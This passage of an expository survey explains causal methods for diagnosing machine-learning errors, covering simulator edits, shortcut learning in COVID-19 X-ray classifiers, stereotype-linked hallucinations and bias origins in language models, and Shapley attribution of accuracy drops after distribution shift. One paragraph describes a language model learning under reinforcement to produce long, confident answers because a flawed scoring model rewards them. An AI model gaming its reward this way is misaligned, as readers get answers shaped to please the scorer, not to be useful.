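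Drenkow and colleagues also tested the method with wrong graphs. Adding up to four false arrows hardly changed the estimates, and removing up to four true ones raised the average error by less than half a point. These results suggest that the method tolerates some mistakes about arrows between recorded factors, but they don't show how it would handle a factor that nobody recorded. Real photographs probably involve such a factor, because what a picture shows affects both the camera settings and the difficulty of the task. For example, people photograph different things at night than at noon. The experiment did not include this effect, because it damaged the images without regard to their content. Public image collections usually lack the camera settings, so Drenkow and colleagues could not test the method on them.

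Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, used real recordings, mostly from European highways, to study a network that detects vehicles with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. They looked for unknown triggering conditions, in ISO's sense, for the network's misses. Two experts drew the first graph, in which weather affects the road surface and the light, these affect reflections, and reflections cause misses. The graph also includes two other causes of misses: occlusion, where an object is partly hidden, and truncation, where it is cut off at the edge of the view.

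Adee and colleagues turned this graph into a Bayesian network, which gives each variable a table of probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. They filled in the tables by counting. If M(u) objects in the training data had the combination of causes u, and the network missed M(u, miss) of them, then

P(miss | u) = M(u, miss) / M(u)

Next they flagged a scene if, according to the tables, more than 5% of its objects had outcomes as improbable as the rarest 5% in the training data. In the test for misses, experts reviewed 62 flagged scenes and could suggest a new triggering condition in 33 of them, with traffic density suggested 20 times.

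When Adee and colleagues added an arrow from traffic density to misses, the number of flagged scenes fell by about 25%. Adding an arrow from traffic density to occlusion reduced the number of scenes flagged for occlusion by about half. They rejected an arrow from vehicle activity (parked, stopped or moving) to misses because it increased the number of flagged scenes by 29%. They left the role of city driving undecided because only 863 of about 200,000 data points came from cities.

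In the revised graph, traffic density confounds the effect of occlusion on misses, so an engineer estimating that effect should compare scenes with similar traffic. Occlusion is a mediator of traffic's effect on misses, so an engineer estimating the total effect of traffic should not adjust for occlusion.

The evidence for the new arrows is weaker than an estimated effect would be, though. Fewer flagged scenes mean that the tables fit the data better, but a variable can improve the fit merely because it accompanies the real cause. Adee and colleagues did not test vehicle dimensions, which the experts named as often as traffic density. If dense traffic contains more vehicles of an awkward size, size may cause part of the apparent effect of density. Adee and colleagues warn that a third, missing variable could explain the effect of traffic density.

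### A sudden change

Sometimes the analyst can do without a complete list of confounders, because the suspected factor changes abruptly. Imagine a camera that counts the furniture in a room, and someone turns off the light. Most other things that affect the count, such as the position of the camera and the arrangement of the furniture, are the same a second later. A regression discontinuity design compares the errors just before and just after such a jump. If the jump happens at time c, then

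effect at c = average error just after c − average error just before c

The design needs a threshold where the suspected factor jumps while every other cause of error changes smoothly. The other causes may still have arrows into the error on the graph, and they may even be unknown. They bias the estimate only if one of them also jumps at the threshold.

*Towards Causal Physical Error Discovery in Video Analytics Systems* (Shaowang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) proposes to search for such jumps automatically. The planned system would track simple measurements, such as image brightness, alongside the network's output. The paper illustrates the idea with surveillance footage and YOLOv3, an object detector from 2018 that counted the people in each frame. In one sequence, a group of people walks into a dark area, and both the brightness and the share of frames with a correct count drop.

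The example is plausible but doesn't quite meet the design's conditions. People enter the shadow one after another over many frames, as Shaowang and colleagues acknowledge, so there is no sharp threshold. As people walk into the shadow, their positions also change, and possibly how much they block one another from view. Shaowang and colleagues measured brightness around the detected objects, so the measurement depends partly on which people the detector finds. They don't estimate the effect, and one sequence would support only a weak estimate.

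They have a stronger argument against the obvious alternative of letting a learning algorithm find the conditions that go with errors. They trained decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict from colour, brightness and edges whether the detector's count would be correct, too high or too low. With three scenes pooled, the tree reached a balanced accuracy of 81% on its training data but 34% on new data. Guessing among three answers gives 33%, so almost none of the many patterns the tree had found applied to new footage.

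### Changing one thing in a scene

In a simulator the analyst can set the factor directly. Resnick, Litany and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Scene BERT*, used CARLA, a driving simulator that stores each scene as a list of vehicles, pedestrians, weather settings and camera settings. They changed one entry in the list, for example a car into a bicycle, and had the simulator draw the scene again. Then they ran an object detector on both pictures and compared its scores:

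δ = score on the edited scene − score on the original scene

The score is higher for confident detections that overlap well with an object's true position. Everything else in the list stays the same, so a large δ must come from the edit.

Random edits can produce absurd scenes, so Resnick and colleagues used a fill-in-the-blank language model, trained on ordinary scenes from the simulator, to propose new values that fitted the rest of the scene. After 10,000 edits, they ranked the kinds of edit by how often they came with a large loss. For example, they counted a bicycle whenever adding one lowered the score by at least 0.2 or removing one raised it by that much. As a check, they built a separate test set for each kind of edit and measured the detector's performance on it. The table gives some of the results.

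| Factor | Edits with a large loss | Detector on the separate test set |
|---|---|---|
| Diamondback bicycle | 24.4% of 123 | very poor |
| Cloudy and dark | 19.4% of 36 | good |
| Car facing the camera | 15% of 20 | poor |
| Cybertruck | 6.4% of 94 | mediocre |
| Cola truck | 6.0% of 198 | reasonable |
| Citroën C3 | 1.6% of 188 | good |
| Mercedes | 1.0% of 206 | good |

The two columns mostly agree, but cloudy, dark weather ranks near the top of the first and caused little trouble in the second. This may be partly due to small numbers, since 19.4% of 36 is only seven edits. The ranking also has a confounder. The language model chose each new value to suit the scene, so bicycles, trucks and dark weather may have gone into different kinds of scenes. Each δ fairly compares two versions of one scene, but the percentages for two kinds of edit come from different scenes. In the separate test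 sets, Resnick and colleagues changed the same vehicles in the same scenes for every type, which avoids this problem at least for the vehicles, and the bicycles were still hard to detect.

Even an edit that changes nothing else in the scene may not isolate the property an engineer wants to test. Resnick and colleagues note that replacing a car with a bicycle can uncover another vehicle behind it. The edit then causes the loss, but the detector may be failing on the newly visible vehicle rather than the bicycle. They left out edits to a vehicle's location for a similar reason. These edits often moved the vehicle out of view, and the result then depended on what stood behind it.

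Fixing the errors gives only modest evidence about what caused them. When Resnick and colleagues added scenes with bicycles to the training data, the detector's average precision on bicycles, a standard score out of 100, rose from below 30 to above 50. Adding scenes on which the detector had done badly for any reason raised it to about 43. Targeting bicycles therefore helped, but much of the gain did not require knowing the cause. Adding any one difficult group also improved the results on all the others, so an improvement in bicycle detection after adding Cybertrucks would not show that a lack of Cybertrucks had caused the bicycle errors.

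An analyst who generates whole scenes can separate factors that usually change together, as Ghosh did with the world models. When he rotated or stretched a room, the models' errors grew, but these changes both gave the models unfamiliar coordinates and moved the walls. He therefore widened a single passing bay in the corridor and left the rest of the corridor unchanged. Errors in predicting an agent's position rose to between two and five times their usual level, while the error averaged over position and speed fell. This suggests that the unfamiliar coordinates caused the errors.

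A companion test is less convincing. Ghosh left another room unchanged but made agents that stepped into a wall reappear on the opposite side. The average error stayed the same, and he concluded that the models coped with the new rule. But a model that had learned the old rule should get the steps into walls wrong, and there may have been too few of them to affect the average.

Drenkow and colleagues also generated scenes, using a program that simulates light and cameras, to compare six systems that divide a picture into objects. Two of them, SPAIR and SPACE, had similar average scores, but lighting and camera settings affected SPACE less. A third system was hardly sensitive to any of the factors but did badly throughout. Someone choosing between the systems would need to know both their average scores and how much the factors affect them.

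### Changing a few words

Text is easier to edit than a photograph, so researchers can run the same kind of experiment on language models without a simulator. In *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether social stereotypes cause models to give answers that contradict the supplied text. They call such answers faithfulness hallucinations.

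In one story, two neighbours receive bad news, and one has to calm the other to stop her from breaking the coffee table. The question is who reacted violently. In one version, the calm neighbour has post-traumatic stress disorder and the violent one has wavy hair, which goes against a stereotype. Another version swaps the two descriptions to match the stereotype. In a neutral version, both neighbours have the same kind of description. The answer choices also include two bystanders.

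The graph has an arrow from the stereotype (B) to the error (H), and arrows into both from other features of the text (Z), such as its length or where the key sentence stands. In texts collected from the internet, Z would confound the comparison. Zhang and colleagues wrote the versions themselves from fixed templates, which cuts the arrow from Z to B. For each pair of versions they recorded whether the model erred on one and not on the other. If b pairs went wrong only in the version that agrees with the stereotype and c pairs only in the version that goes against it, the test statistic is

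X = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Zhang and colleagues tested seven language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3, all since superseded, on stereotypes about age, disability, gender, religion and social class. In 32 of the 35 combinations of model and stereotype, the models made significantly more errors (at the 5% level) when the text went against the stereotype than when it agreed. Compared with neutral text, going against the stereotype raised the error rate significantly in 34 combinations. Agreeing with the stereotype lowered the error rate significantly in only 19 combinations, by their count, and raised it in a few.

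X grows with the number of texts as well as with the size of the effect, so a small effect can produce a large X. If 20 pairs go wrong one way and 10 the other, X is 3.3. With ten times as many pairs in the same proportions, X is 33. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3 had similar overall values of X, about 15 and 16, for the two stereotyped versions. But GPT-4o-mini erred on fewer than 6% of the texts in every version, so the stereotype can't have changed its error rate by as much as 6 percentage points.

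The experiment has a built-in check, similar to the world model that never received a graph. Zhang and colleagues found that the stereotype affected how often the models mistook one neighbour for the other, but had no significant effect on how often they chose the bystanders. If texts that go against a stereotype were simply more confusing, the models should have chosen the bystanders more often too.

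It is still unclear whether social bias in particular is the cause. A model might misread a story in which a mouse chases a cat in the same way, because that also goes against expectation. Testing stories with surprising but socially neutral roles would help to decide this. The existing neutral versions are also harder to compare with the other two, because giving both neighbours the same kind of description may make them harder to tell apart. The most reliable result is the difference between the versions that agree with the stereotype and those that go against it, since they contain almost the same words in a different order.

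### From the simulator to the road

One objection to the driving experiments is that simulated bicycles differ from real ones. Resnick and colleagues trained and tested their detector on simulated scenes, so their results concern a detector with no training on real streets. A company could run the same edits on a detector trained on real video, but it would then have to determine whether any errors were due to the bicycles themselves or to how the simulator draws them.

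A simulator can be wrong in at least two ways. It may contain the wrong mix of conditions, such as too many highways, which is fairly easy to correct by reweighting if the error rates for each condition are right. Or the error rates within each condition may be wrong because the simulated pictures lack something that affects the detector. Reweighting can't correct this, and nobody can discover it from simulated pictures alone.

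The available evidence mostly concerns moves from one simulated setting to another. In experiments by Resnick and colleagues, the ranking of the worst factors was more dependable than the size of their effects. The same groups were hard for detectors they trained on four separate sets of scenes. When they repeated their edits with random values instead of plausible ones, the three most harmful vehicle types were again bicycles. However, random edits caused a large change in the score 13.2% of the time, compared with 10.2% for plausible ones, and the rate for the Mercedes rose from 1.0% to 3.8%.

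The results of Drenkow and colleagues also suggest caution about effect sizes, since how much the same noise harmed performance varied greatly with the other damage in the images. In Ghosh's recordings, random actions reduced errors when agents behaved in new ways in a familiar room. When he rearranged the room, the models trained on the most random recordings had a median error 5.3 times their own error in the original room, compared with 1.9 times for those trained on the least random. Part of that difference may arise because the first group started from a lower error, but the advantage clearly did not carry over in full.

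A direct test would repeat a few of the simulated edits in the real world. Engineers could put a bicycle and then a car in the same spot in front of a parked test vehicle, in the same light, and check whether the detector's results differ as they did in the simulator. This is too slow for 10,000 edits but feasible for the handful at the top of the list. Resnick and colleagues hope instead to edit real recordings, using methods that reconstruct a scene from video and can then move its objects. The edited picture would still be partly artificial, but the street, the light and the camera would be real.

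## How do training data turn into systematic errors?

The simplest way training data can cause a systematic error is by having too few examples, which may be part of why the simulated driving detector missed bicycles. Plentiful data can also cause one if an irrelevant feature tends to accompany the right answer.

Most training procedures look for the model h with the smallest average loss on n examples:

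minimise (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, such as an X-ray, and yᵢ is its label, the answer the model should give. Using any feature that helps predict the label lowers this average, whatever the reason for the connection. A feature is a shortcut if the model relies on it and its connection to the label holds in the training data but not in general.

### Shortcuts from a common cause

Suppose engineers train a network to recognise a lung disease on X-rays. They take half their images from hospital A, where 90% of the patients have the disease, and half from hospital B, where 10% do. Radiographers put a small marker on each X-ray to show left and right, and the markers at A are round while those at B are square. The choice of hospital affects both the marker and the label, so the graph contains the path marker ← hospital → disease.

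The disease also leaves signs in the lungs. Suppose these signs point to the right answer for 80% of both sick and healthy patients at either hospital. A network that uses only the lungs is then right 80% of the time, compared with 90% for one that uses only the marker. The most accurate yes-or-no rule for these images uses only the marker, because the marker is more often right when the two disagree. With a round marker and clear lungs, for example, the odds of disease are 9 × 1/4, a probability of 69%.

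At a third hospital, where every X-ray has a round marker and half the patients are sick, this rule labels every patient sick and is right half the time. If the engineers had taken equal numbers of sick and healthy patients from each hospital, the marker would not have predicted sickness, and the same network could have learned to use the lungs. With a million more images in the original proportions, the marker would still be right 90% of the time.

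### Shortcuts from selection

A shortcut can also arise without a common cause, when the feature and the label both affect which examples get into the training data. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule* (Sourlos, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a hypothetical hospital that screens people for lung cancer. People come because they live nearby or because they are at high risk, so participation is a collider. Among the participants, those who live far away are mostly at high risk, so a model may learn to predict risk from a patient's address.

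In their version most of the neighbours are students, who are at low risk, so address and risk would be correlated even without selection. A cleaner version has 1,000 people living near the hospital and 1,000 far away, with 20% of each group at high risk. The hospital scans all the neighbours but only the high-risk people from far away. Its records then contain 1,000 neighbours, 200 of them at high risk, and 200 distant patients, all at high risk. A model trained on these records to predict risk from address alone will label every distant person high-risk and every neighbour low-risk. In the whole population it will be wrong about 800 distant people and 200 neighbours.

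This is harder to fix than the problem with the markers. Engineers who know which hospital each X-ray came from can rebalance the images, but reweighting the screening records can't recover data on the 800 low-risk people who were never scanned.

Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, use a similar graph for language models. A question X has two causes, its subject matter E and its logical structure S, and only the structure determines the answer Y:

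E → X ← S → Y

The question is a collider, so holding it fixed can link its subject to its structure, and through the structure to the answer. For example, a question that mentions lung cancer may pull the model towards an answer about smoking, whatever the question's logic. Gui and Ji write the model's prediction as a sum over all subjects e and structures s:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | s) P(s | X) P(e | X, s)

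The last factor, P(e | X, s), can't cause the bias attributed to it, because its values add up to one for any given s, so it drops out of the sum. The error can still enter through P(s | X). If the wording leaves the logic partly unclear, and the training texts usually pair certain subjects with certain kinds of logic, the model will infer the logic from the subject.

### Predicting effects and predicting causes

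The direction of the arrow between input and label also affects which errors appear after a distribution shift. A model that estimates the risk of lung cancer from a person's smoking history predicts an effect from one of its causes. A network that recognises a disease on an X-ray predicts a cause from its effects, because the disease changes the picture. The probabilities split up differently in the two cases:

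- inputs cause the label: P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x)
- the label causes the inputs: P(x, y) = P(y) P(x | y)

The last factor in each line describes how the cause produces the effect, and it can stay the same when the factor before it changes. If the smoking model is used in a town with more smokers, P(x) changes, but the P(y | x) that the model learned is still correct as long as smoking does the same harm there. The model's error rate may still rise, for instance if the training data included few heavy smokers.

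If the X-ray network moves to a hospital with fewer sick patients, P(y) changes, and P(y | x) changes with it even though the disease looks the same. Suppose certain lung signs appear in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. When half the patients are sick, a patient with the signs has an 80% chance of being sick. When only 50 in 1,000 are sick, 40 of them show the signs, but so do 190 of the 950 healthy patients, so the chance falls to 40/230, or 17%. A network that still reports 80% is badly wrong, though it has used no shortcut. Someone who knows the new share of sick patients can correct it without retraining, by multiplying the odds of 4 by the new ratio of sick to healthy, 50/950. This correction would not fix a network that relied on the markers, because the connection between marker and disease has changed.

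Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, offers a theorem about such shifts. It holds that any model using spurious features will do badly in some environment, while a model that uses only the causal features x_C, and predicts

h*(x) = E[Y | x_C],

reaches the best achievable error in every environment. The proof assumes that the input contains the causes of the label. This suits the smoking model, but nothing in an X-ray causes the disease, so the theorem gives little guidance there. It also treats the best achievable error as the same everywhere. If the outcomes of heavy smokers are harder to predict than those of non-smokers, even a perfect model will make more errors in a town with more heavy smokers.

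### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In 2020, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Images of the disease were scarce, so many teams took positive images from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this near worst-case confounding, because every systematic difference between the sources, such as the style of the markers, also predicted the label.

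DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way. Their first dataset took its negative images from ChestX-ray14, which contains 112,120 X-rays from one hospital in the United States. Its positive images came from GitHub-COVID, a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers. The second dataset was meant to be fairer and drew both kinds of image from the Valencia region of Spain. It combined 96,270 negative images from one hospital with 1,596 positive images from several hospitals, taken over a different period.

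DeGrave and colleagues tested each network on new images from its own dataset and then on the other dataset. They measured the AUC, the probability that a network gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Networks trained on either dataset scored above 0.99 on new images from that dataset. On images from the dataset they were not trained on, the AUC fell to 0.76 for one group of networks and 0.70 for the other. The two groups lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing, respectively.

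DeGrave and colleagues tested several other possible causes of such a drop. One was that complex networks are especially prone to shortcuts, but two simpler models showed the same gap. Another was that the label meant different things in the two datasets, since images in scientific papers probably show clear signs of the disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. The gap remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it.

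They then intervened on the images by swapping the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, and compared the networks' outputs before and after. With the marker from the positive image, the negative image's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost exactly one half. The positive image's probability fell only from above 99.99% to about 99%, so other features were enough to keep it positive. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. In the negative image, only about four of these raised the output more than the marker did, and in the positive image none lowered it as much. The swap shows that the marker affected the output for these images, but not how much of the drop in AUC came from markers.

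Patient position and the direction of the X-ray beam also differed between sources. In the Spanish data, the beam passed from front to back in 58% of images from the positive source and 5% of images from the negative source. In the first dataset, the proportions were 26% and 40%. A network that learned from the Spanish images to treat a front-to-back view as a sign of COVID-19 would have made errors on the first dataset as a result.

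Some shortcuts also work at a new hospital. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network can gain accuracy at both by recognising a patient's sex. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn that a good result on outside data does not prove that a network has learned signs of the disease. They also conclude that such signs account for only a minority of the networks' performance. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from shortcuts.

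One common remedy, training a network to discard any information that reveals which source an image came from, could not have worked here. When all positive images come from one source and all negative ones from the other, information that reveals the disease also reveals the source, so the network would have to discard it too.

These networks probably did little direct harm. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) quotes DeGrave as saying that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors mostly relied on laboratory tests. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each recognise one property of an image to test whether that property alone could separate positive from negative images. Sharpness and contrast could do so in COVIDx, a widely available collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections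 curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts, such as markers or patient position.

### Where language models get their biases

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text, or missing pieces, in an enormous collection of writing. In instruction tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of requests with good answers. Either stage could cause a systematic error in the finished model. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the effects of the two stages on 32 cognitive biases, which are tendencies towards irrational judgement that psychologists have found in people. For instance, a model may prefer a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", though the two are equally good.

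To measure a bias, they compared a model's answers to two versions of a question, only one of which contained something that might trigger the bias. In a test of anchoring, both versions asked what share of resources to allocate, and one first asked whether the share should be more than 74%. For most of the biases the score was

m = k (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where a₁ is the neutral answer, a₂ is the answer to the version with the trigger, and k is 1 or −1, so that a positive score means a bias in the expected direction. If the model allocates 40% without the anchor and 50% with it, the score is 0.2.

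Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples. Itzhak and colleagues therefore trained each combination three times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine these chance events. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, but some of the bias scores changed a lot. The model OLMo scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, the preference for keeping things as they are. Someone who trained it only once could have reported a bias in either direction.

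Itzhak and colleagues averaged the bias scores over the seeds to get steadier estimates, then compared these with the scores of the original, fully tuned models. Across biases, the correlation was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. They call these correlations strong, but the averages account for only about a quarter of the variation in the original scores for OLMo and about a third for T5.

For the main experiment, Itzhak and colleagues tuned each of the two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, on two sets of instructions, Tulu-2 and Flan. OLMo's makers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a set of dialogues, and T5's makers had tuned theirs on Flan, which covers more than a thousand language tasks. If instructions cause a bias, its score should vary with the instruction set, and if pretraining causes it, the score should vary with the pretrained model. The table gives the average scores for three of the biases.

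| | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The framing effect (reacting to how a choice is worded) and belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) varied with the pretrained model. Loss aversion, which gives losses more weight than equal gains, varied with the instructions.

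To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in a space with 32 dimensions and asked which grouping put similar models together. They used several measures, including the silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is a model's average distance to others in its own group and b is its average distance to the other group. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and 0 means no separation. Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104, grouping by instructions 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Only the first was statistically significant, although the grouping by instructions also became significant when they used the scores for individual scenarios.

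Pretraining therefore mattered more than the choice of instructions, but 0.104 is still close to zero. Models with different pretraining were on average only 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining, and models with different instructions were only 4% further apart than models with the same instructions. Much of the variation between models followed neither pretraining nor instructions.

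Whether pretraining is the main cause also depends on which intervention is considered. Before instruction tuning, both models had scores close to zero for belief bias on valid arguments. After their makers' own tuning, OLMo's score was −0.32 and T5's was 0.50. Tuning a model at all had a large effect on this bias, while swapping one set of instructions for the other had almost none. Pretraining and instruction tuning interact, much like the network and the dim light in the clinic, so the bias cannot be divided into separate shares for each.

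The experiment also used models that are small compared with today's leading systems. OLMo has 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and T5 has 11 billion. The two models differ in architecture as well as in pretraining data, so the result does not show that the data caused the difference. To save computing time, Itzhak and colleagues used a tuning method that trains only a small set of added parameters, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. This may have weakened the effect of the instructions. With the added-parameter method, T5 tuned on Flan scored 0.10 for belief bias on valid arguments, a fifth of the original version's score.

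They found the same pattern in six fully tuned models that other groups had built on Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, so the less compute-intensive tuning is less likely to explain the result. However, they did not control how those groups trained the models, and the models were no larger than their own.

### Does more data cure the confusion?

Researchers disagree about whether larger models and more data will get rid of errors like these. Fokoué argues that they can't by themselves, because data that record only which things occur together do not, in general, determine what would happen under an intervention. He stresses that this limit is mathematical. For example, a billion more frames would not settle whether road type is a confounder or a mediator in the pedestrian detector's table.

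The variety in a very large data collection helps only when it breaks the connection between marker and disease, as when each hospital supplies equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. If twenty hospitals each have their own marker and their own proportion of sick patients, a large network can learn all twenty markers. Gui and Ji suggest that learning from sufficiently random data comes close to learning from an experiment with random interventions. This can happen, but only if the randomness breaks that connection. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) also says that adding data does not necessarily prevent shortcuts, and that shortcuts are not confined to COVID-19.

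Errors can also arise when the data don't record a difference between their sources. Suppose a round marker means a 90% chance of disease at one hospital and 50% at another. A network that can't distinguish the hospitals will learn a probability between the two and be wrong at both, even with unlimited images from each. A larger network may identify the hospital from other details and learn a separate rule for each, but it would still have no rule for a hospital missing from its data.

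Language models have another advantage, which is that their training data include text about causes, such as reports of clinical trials, repair manuals and explanations of why correlation is not causation. A model that has learned from a trial report that a drug lowered blood pressure can predict the effect of prescribing it without inferring this from hospital records. Fokoué's limit allows for this, since it applies to systems without extra causal knowledge, which text can supply. He replies that apparent causal reasoning in such models must come from regularities in the training data rather than genuine understanding. For estimating how often a model gives wrong answers, whether those regularities hold for the questions it is asked matters more than whether its understanding is genuine.

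A language model that can explain confounding correctly might still answer a logic question from its subject matter instead of its logic. Gui and Ji tried to prevent this by replacing the events in a question with random letters, so that "husbands set the alarm" might become "A = 1". This removes the associations from pretraining and keeps the logic the same. After training on 100 such examples, models with about 3 billion parameters did better on two reasoning tests than models given ordinary fine-tuning, and better than some larger models. This suggests that familiar subjects had been interfering with reasoning the models could do. But GPT-4o-mini substituted the letters in both training and testing, so the small models did not perform the whole task alone.

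The 2025 results of Itzhak and colleagues are also evidence against the idea that varied text removes every bias. Pretraining uses by far the most varied data, yet it influenced the biases more than the instruction data did. One likely reason is that the people who wrote the text have many of the same biases, so more text by similar writers would teach a model these biases more accurately. None of the models had more than 11 billion parameters, so the experiment provides little evidence about much larger ones.

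A model that can act is in a better position to learn about cause and effect than one that only reads. If it runs a program, changes one line and runs it again, it has intervened and seen the result. Models that also learn by trial and error do not fit Fokoué's description of virtually all current language models as learning only from observational data. In reinforcement learning, each answer a model produces is an intervention on the score it receives, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers that score well.

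These experiments are informative only about what the score measures, though. Fokoué's example is a scoring model that learned from people's ratings of answers. If people tended to give higher ratings to long, confident answers with bullet points, the scoring model may reward those features directly. The language model can then learn from valid experiments that longer answers cause higher scores, but more experiments of this kind will not show whether longer answers are more useful to readers.

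## Why does a model get worse when it is moved to a new setting?

Hundreds of hospitals in the United States use a model from Epic to estimate patients' risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model did substantially worse in practice than Epic had claimed, as Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky note in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). A shortcut could explain such a drop, but so could older patients, different record-keeping or a change in how doctors treat the illness. Several of these causes often occur together, and the developers see only the total drop in performance.

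### Mechanisms that change separately

A causal graph gives the analyst a list of the things that can change. It splits the joint distribution of all the variables into one factor per variable:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = Π P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

Each factor is a mechanism, which describes how a variable depends on its direct causes. If a variable has no causes in the graph, its mechanism is its distribution. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) gives the example of people's activity on a service. Activity can change because more of the users are young, which is a change in P(demographics), or because the same mix of users behaves differently, which is a change in P(activity | demographics).

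The list depends on the direction of the arrows. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, give an example with two variables, X and Y, where one causes the other and the effect equals the cause plus noise. A model predicts Y as φ times X. When the average of the cause goes from μ₁ to μ₂, the model's mean squared error changes by

(1 − φ)² (μ₂² − μ₁²)

The observed change is the same whether X causes Y or Y causes X, but it comes from P(X) in the first case and from P(Y) in the second. The analyst therefore has to supply the causal graph, and with a wrong graph can attribute the model's drop in performance to the wrong distribution.

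### Dividing a drop of 20 points

In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) had already used causal graphs to attribute changes in data, such as the difference between men's and women's incomes, to mechanisms. But a small change in the data may harm a particular model much more than a large one does, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the change in performance itself to mechanisms.

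In an invented example, a model predicts which patients will return to hospital within a month. Its accuracy is 90% at the hospital that supplied its training data (the source) and 70% at a second hospital (the target). The graph has an arrow from the patients' features X to the outcome Y. The only feature whose distribution differs is age, with older patients making up 20% of the source and 60% of the target. The link between features and outcomes differs too, so the model's accuracy has changed within each age group:

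| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 93% | 78% |
| Target | 85% | 60% |

At a hospital with the target's ages and the source's outcomes, the model's accuracy would be 0.4 × 93% + 0.6 × 78% = 84%. With the source's ages and the target's outcomes, it would be 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60% = 80%.

Zhang and colleagues use the game theorists' word "coalition" for a set S of mechanisms that have switched to their target versions while the rest stay as they were. The value of a coalition is the resulting change in performance:

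Val(S) = performance with S switched − performance at the source

In the example, switching P(X) alone lowers performance by 6 points, switching P(Y | X) alone lowers it by 10, and switching both lowers it by 20, which is 4 more than the sum of the separate effects. The extra 4 points arise because the change in outcomes lowers performance by 18 points among older patients but by 8 among younger ones, and the target has 40 percentage points more older patients (0.4 × (18 − 8) = 4). As with the network and the dim light in the clinic, these 4 points come from the combination of the two changes.

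An analyst who switches the mechanisms one at a time will assign the 4 points to whichever comes last:

| | Points for ages, P(X) | Points for outcomes given features |
|---|---|---|
| Ages first (90 → 84 → 70) | 6 | 14 |
| Outcomes first (90 → 80 → 70) | 10 | 10 |
| Average of the two orders | 8 | 12 |

The average is the Shapley value. With n mechanisms, the share of mechanism d is

Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ Val(S ∪ {d}) − Val(S) ]

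where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out d. The second bracket is the effect of switching d after everything in S. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before d. With two mechanisms it is always ½, so the share of P(X) is ½ × (−6) + ½ × (−20 + 10) = −8, and the share of P(Y | X) is ½ × (−10) + ½ × (−20 + 6) = −12.

Averaging over orders is a convention, but there are reasons for it. As with a fixed order, the shares add up to the total, and a mechanism that has not changed gets a share of zero. Averaging also keeps the answers consistent when the source and target are swapped. With a fixed order that puts ages first, the ages account for a loss of 6 points in the move to the new hospital but a gain of 10 points in the move back, whereas Shapley shares only change sign.

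Still, the shares don't predict how much accuracy would rise from undoing just one of the changes. At the target, restoring the old ages would raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, and restoring the old outcomes would raise it to 84%. Someone choosing between these remedies needs to compare those gains of 10 and 14 points rather than the shares of 8 and 12.

### Estimating performance in a population that doesn't exist

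No real hospital combines the target's age mix with the source's outcomes, so Zhang and colleagues use importance weighting to estimate how the model would perform at such a hospital. They weight each source record by its probability at the imagined hospital divided by its probability at the source. An older patient gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and a younger one 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Out of 100 source patients, the 20 older ones then count as 60 and the 80 younger ones as 40, which gives the 84%.

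To switch P(Y | X) instead, the weights must depend on the outcome. If older patients are otherwise alike, those for whom the model was right get a weight of 60/78 (0.77), and those for whom it was wrong get 40/22 (1.82). To switch both mechanisms, the analyst multiplies the two weights.

Real records have too many features for such a table. Zhang and colleagues train classifiers to guess whether a record came from the source or the target. If the two samples are equally large and a classifier gives a record the probability r of coming from the target, the weight for P(X) is r/(1 − r). For the mechanism of a variable x with direct causes pa, they use two classifiers, one of which sees only the causes:

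w = [ r(x, pa) / (1 − r(x, pa)) ] ÷ [ r(pa) / (1 − r(pa)) ]

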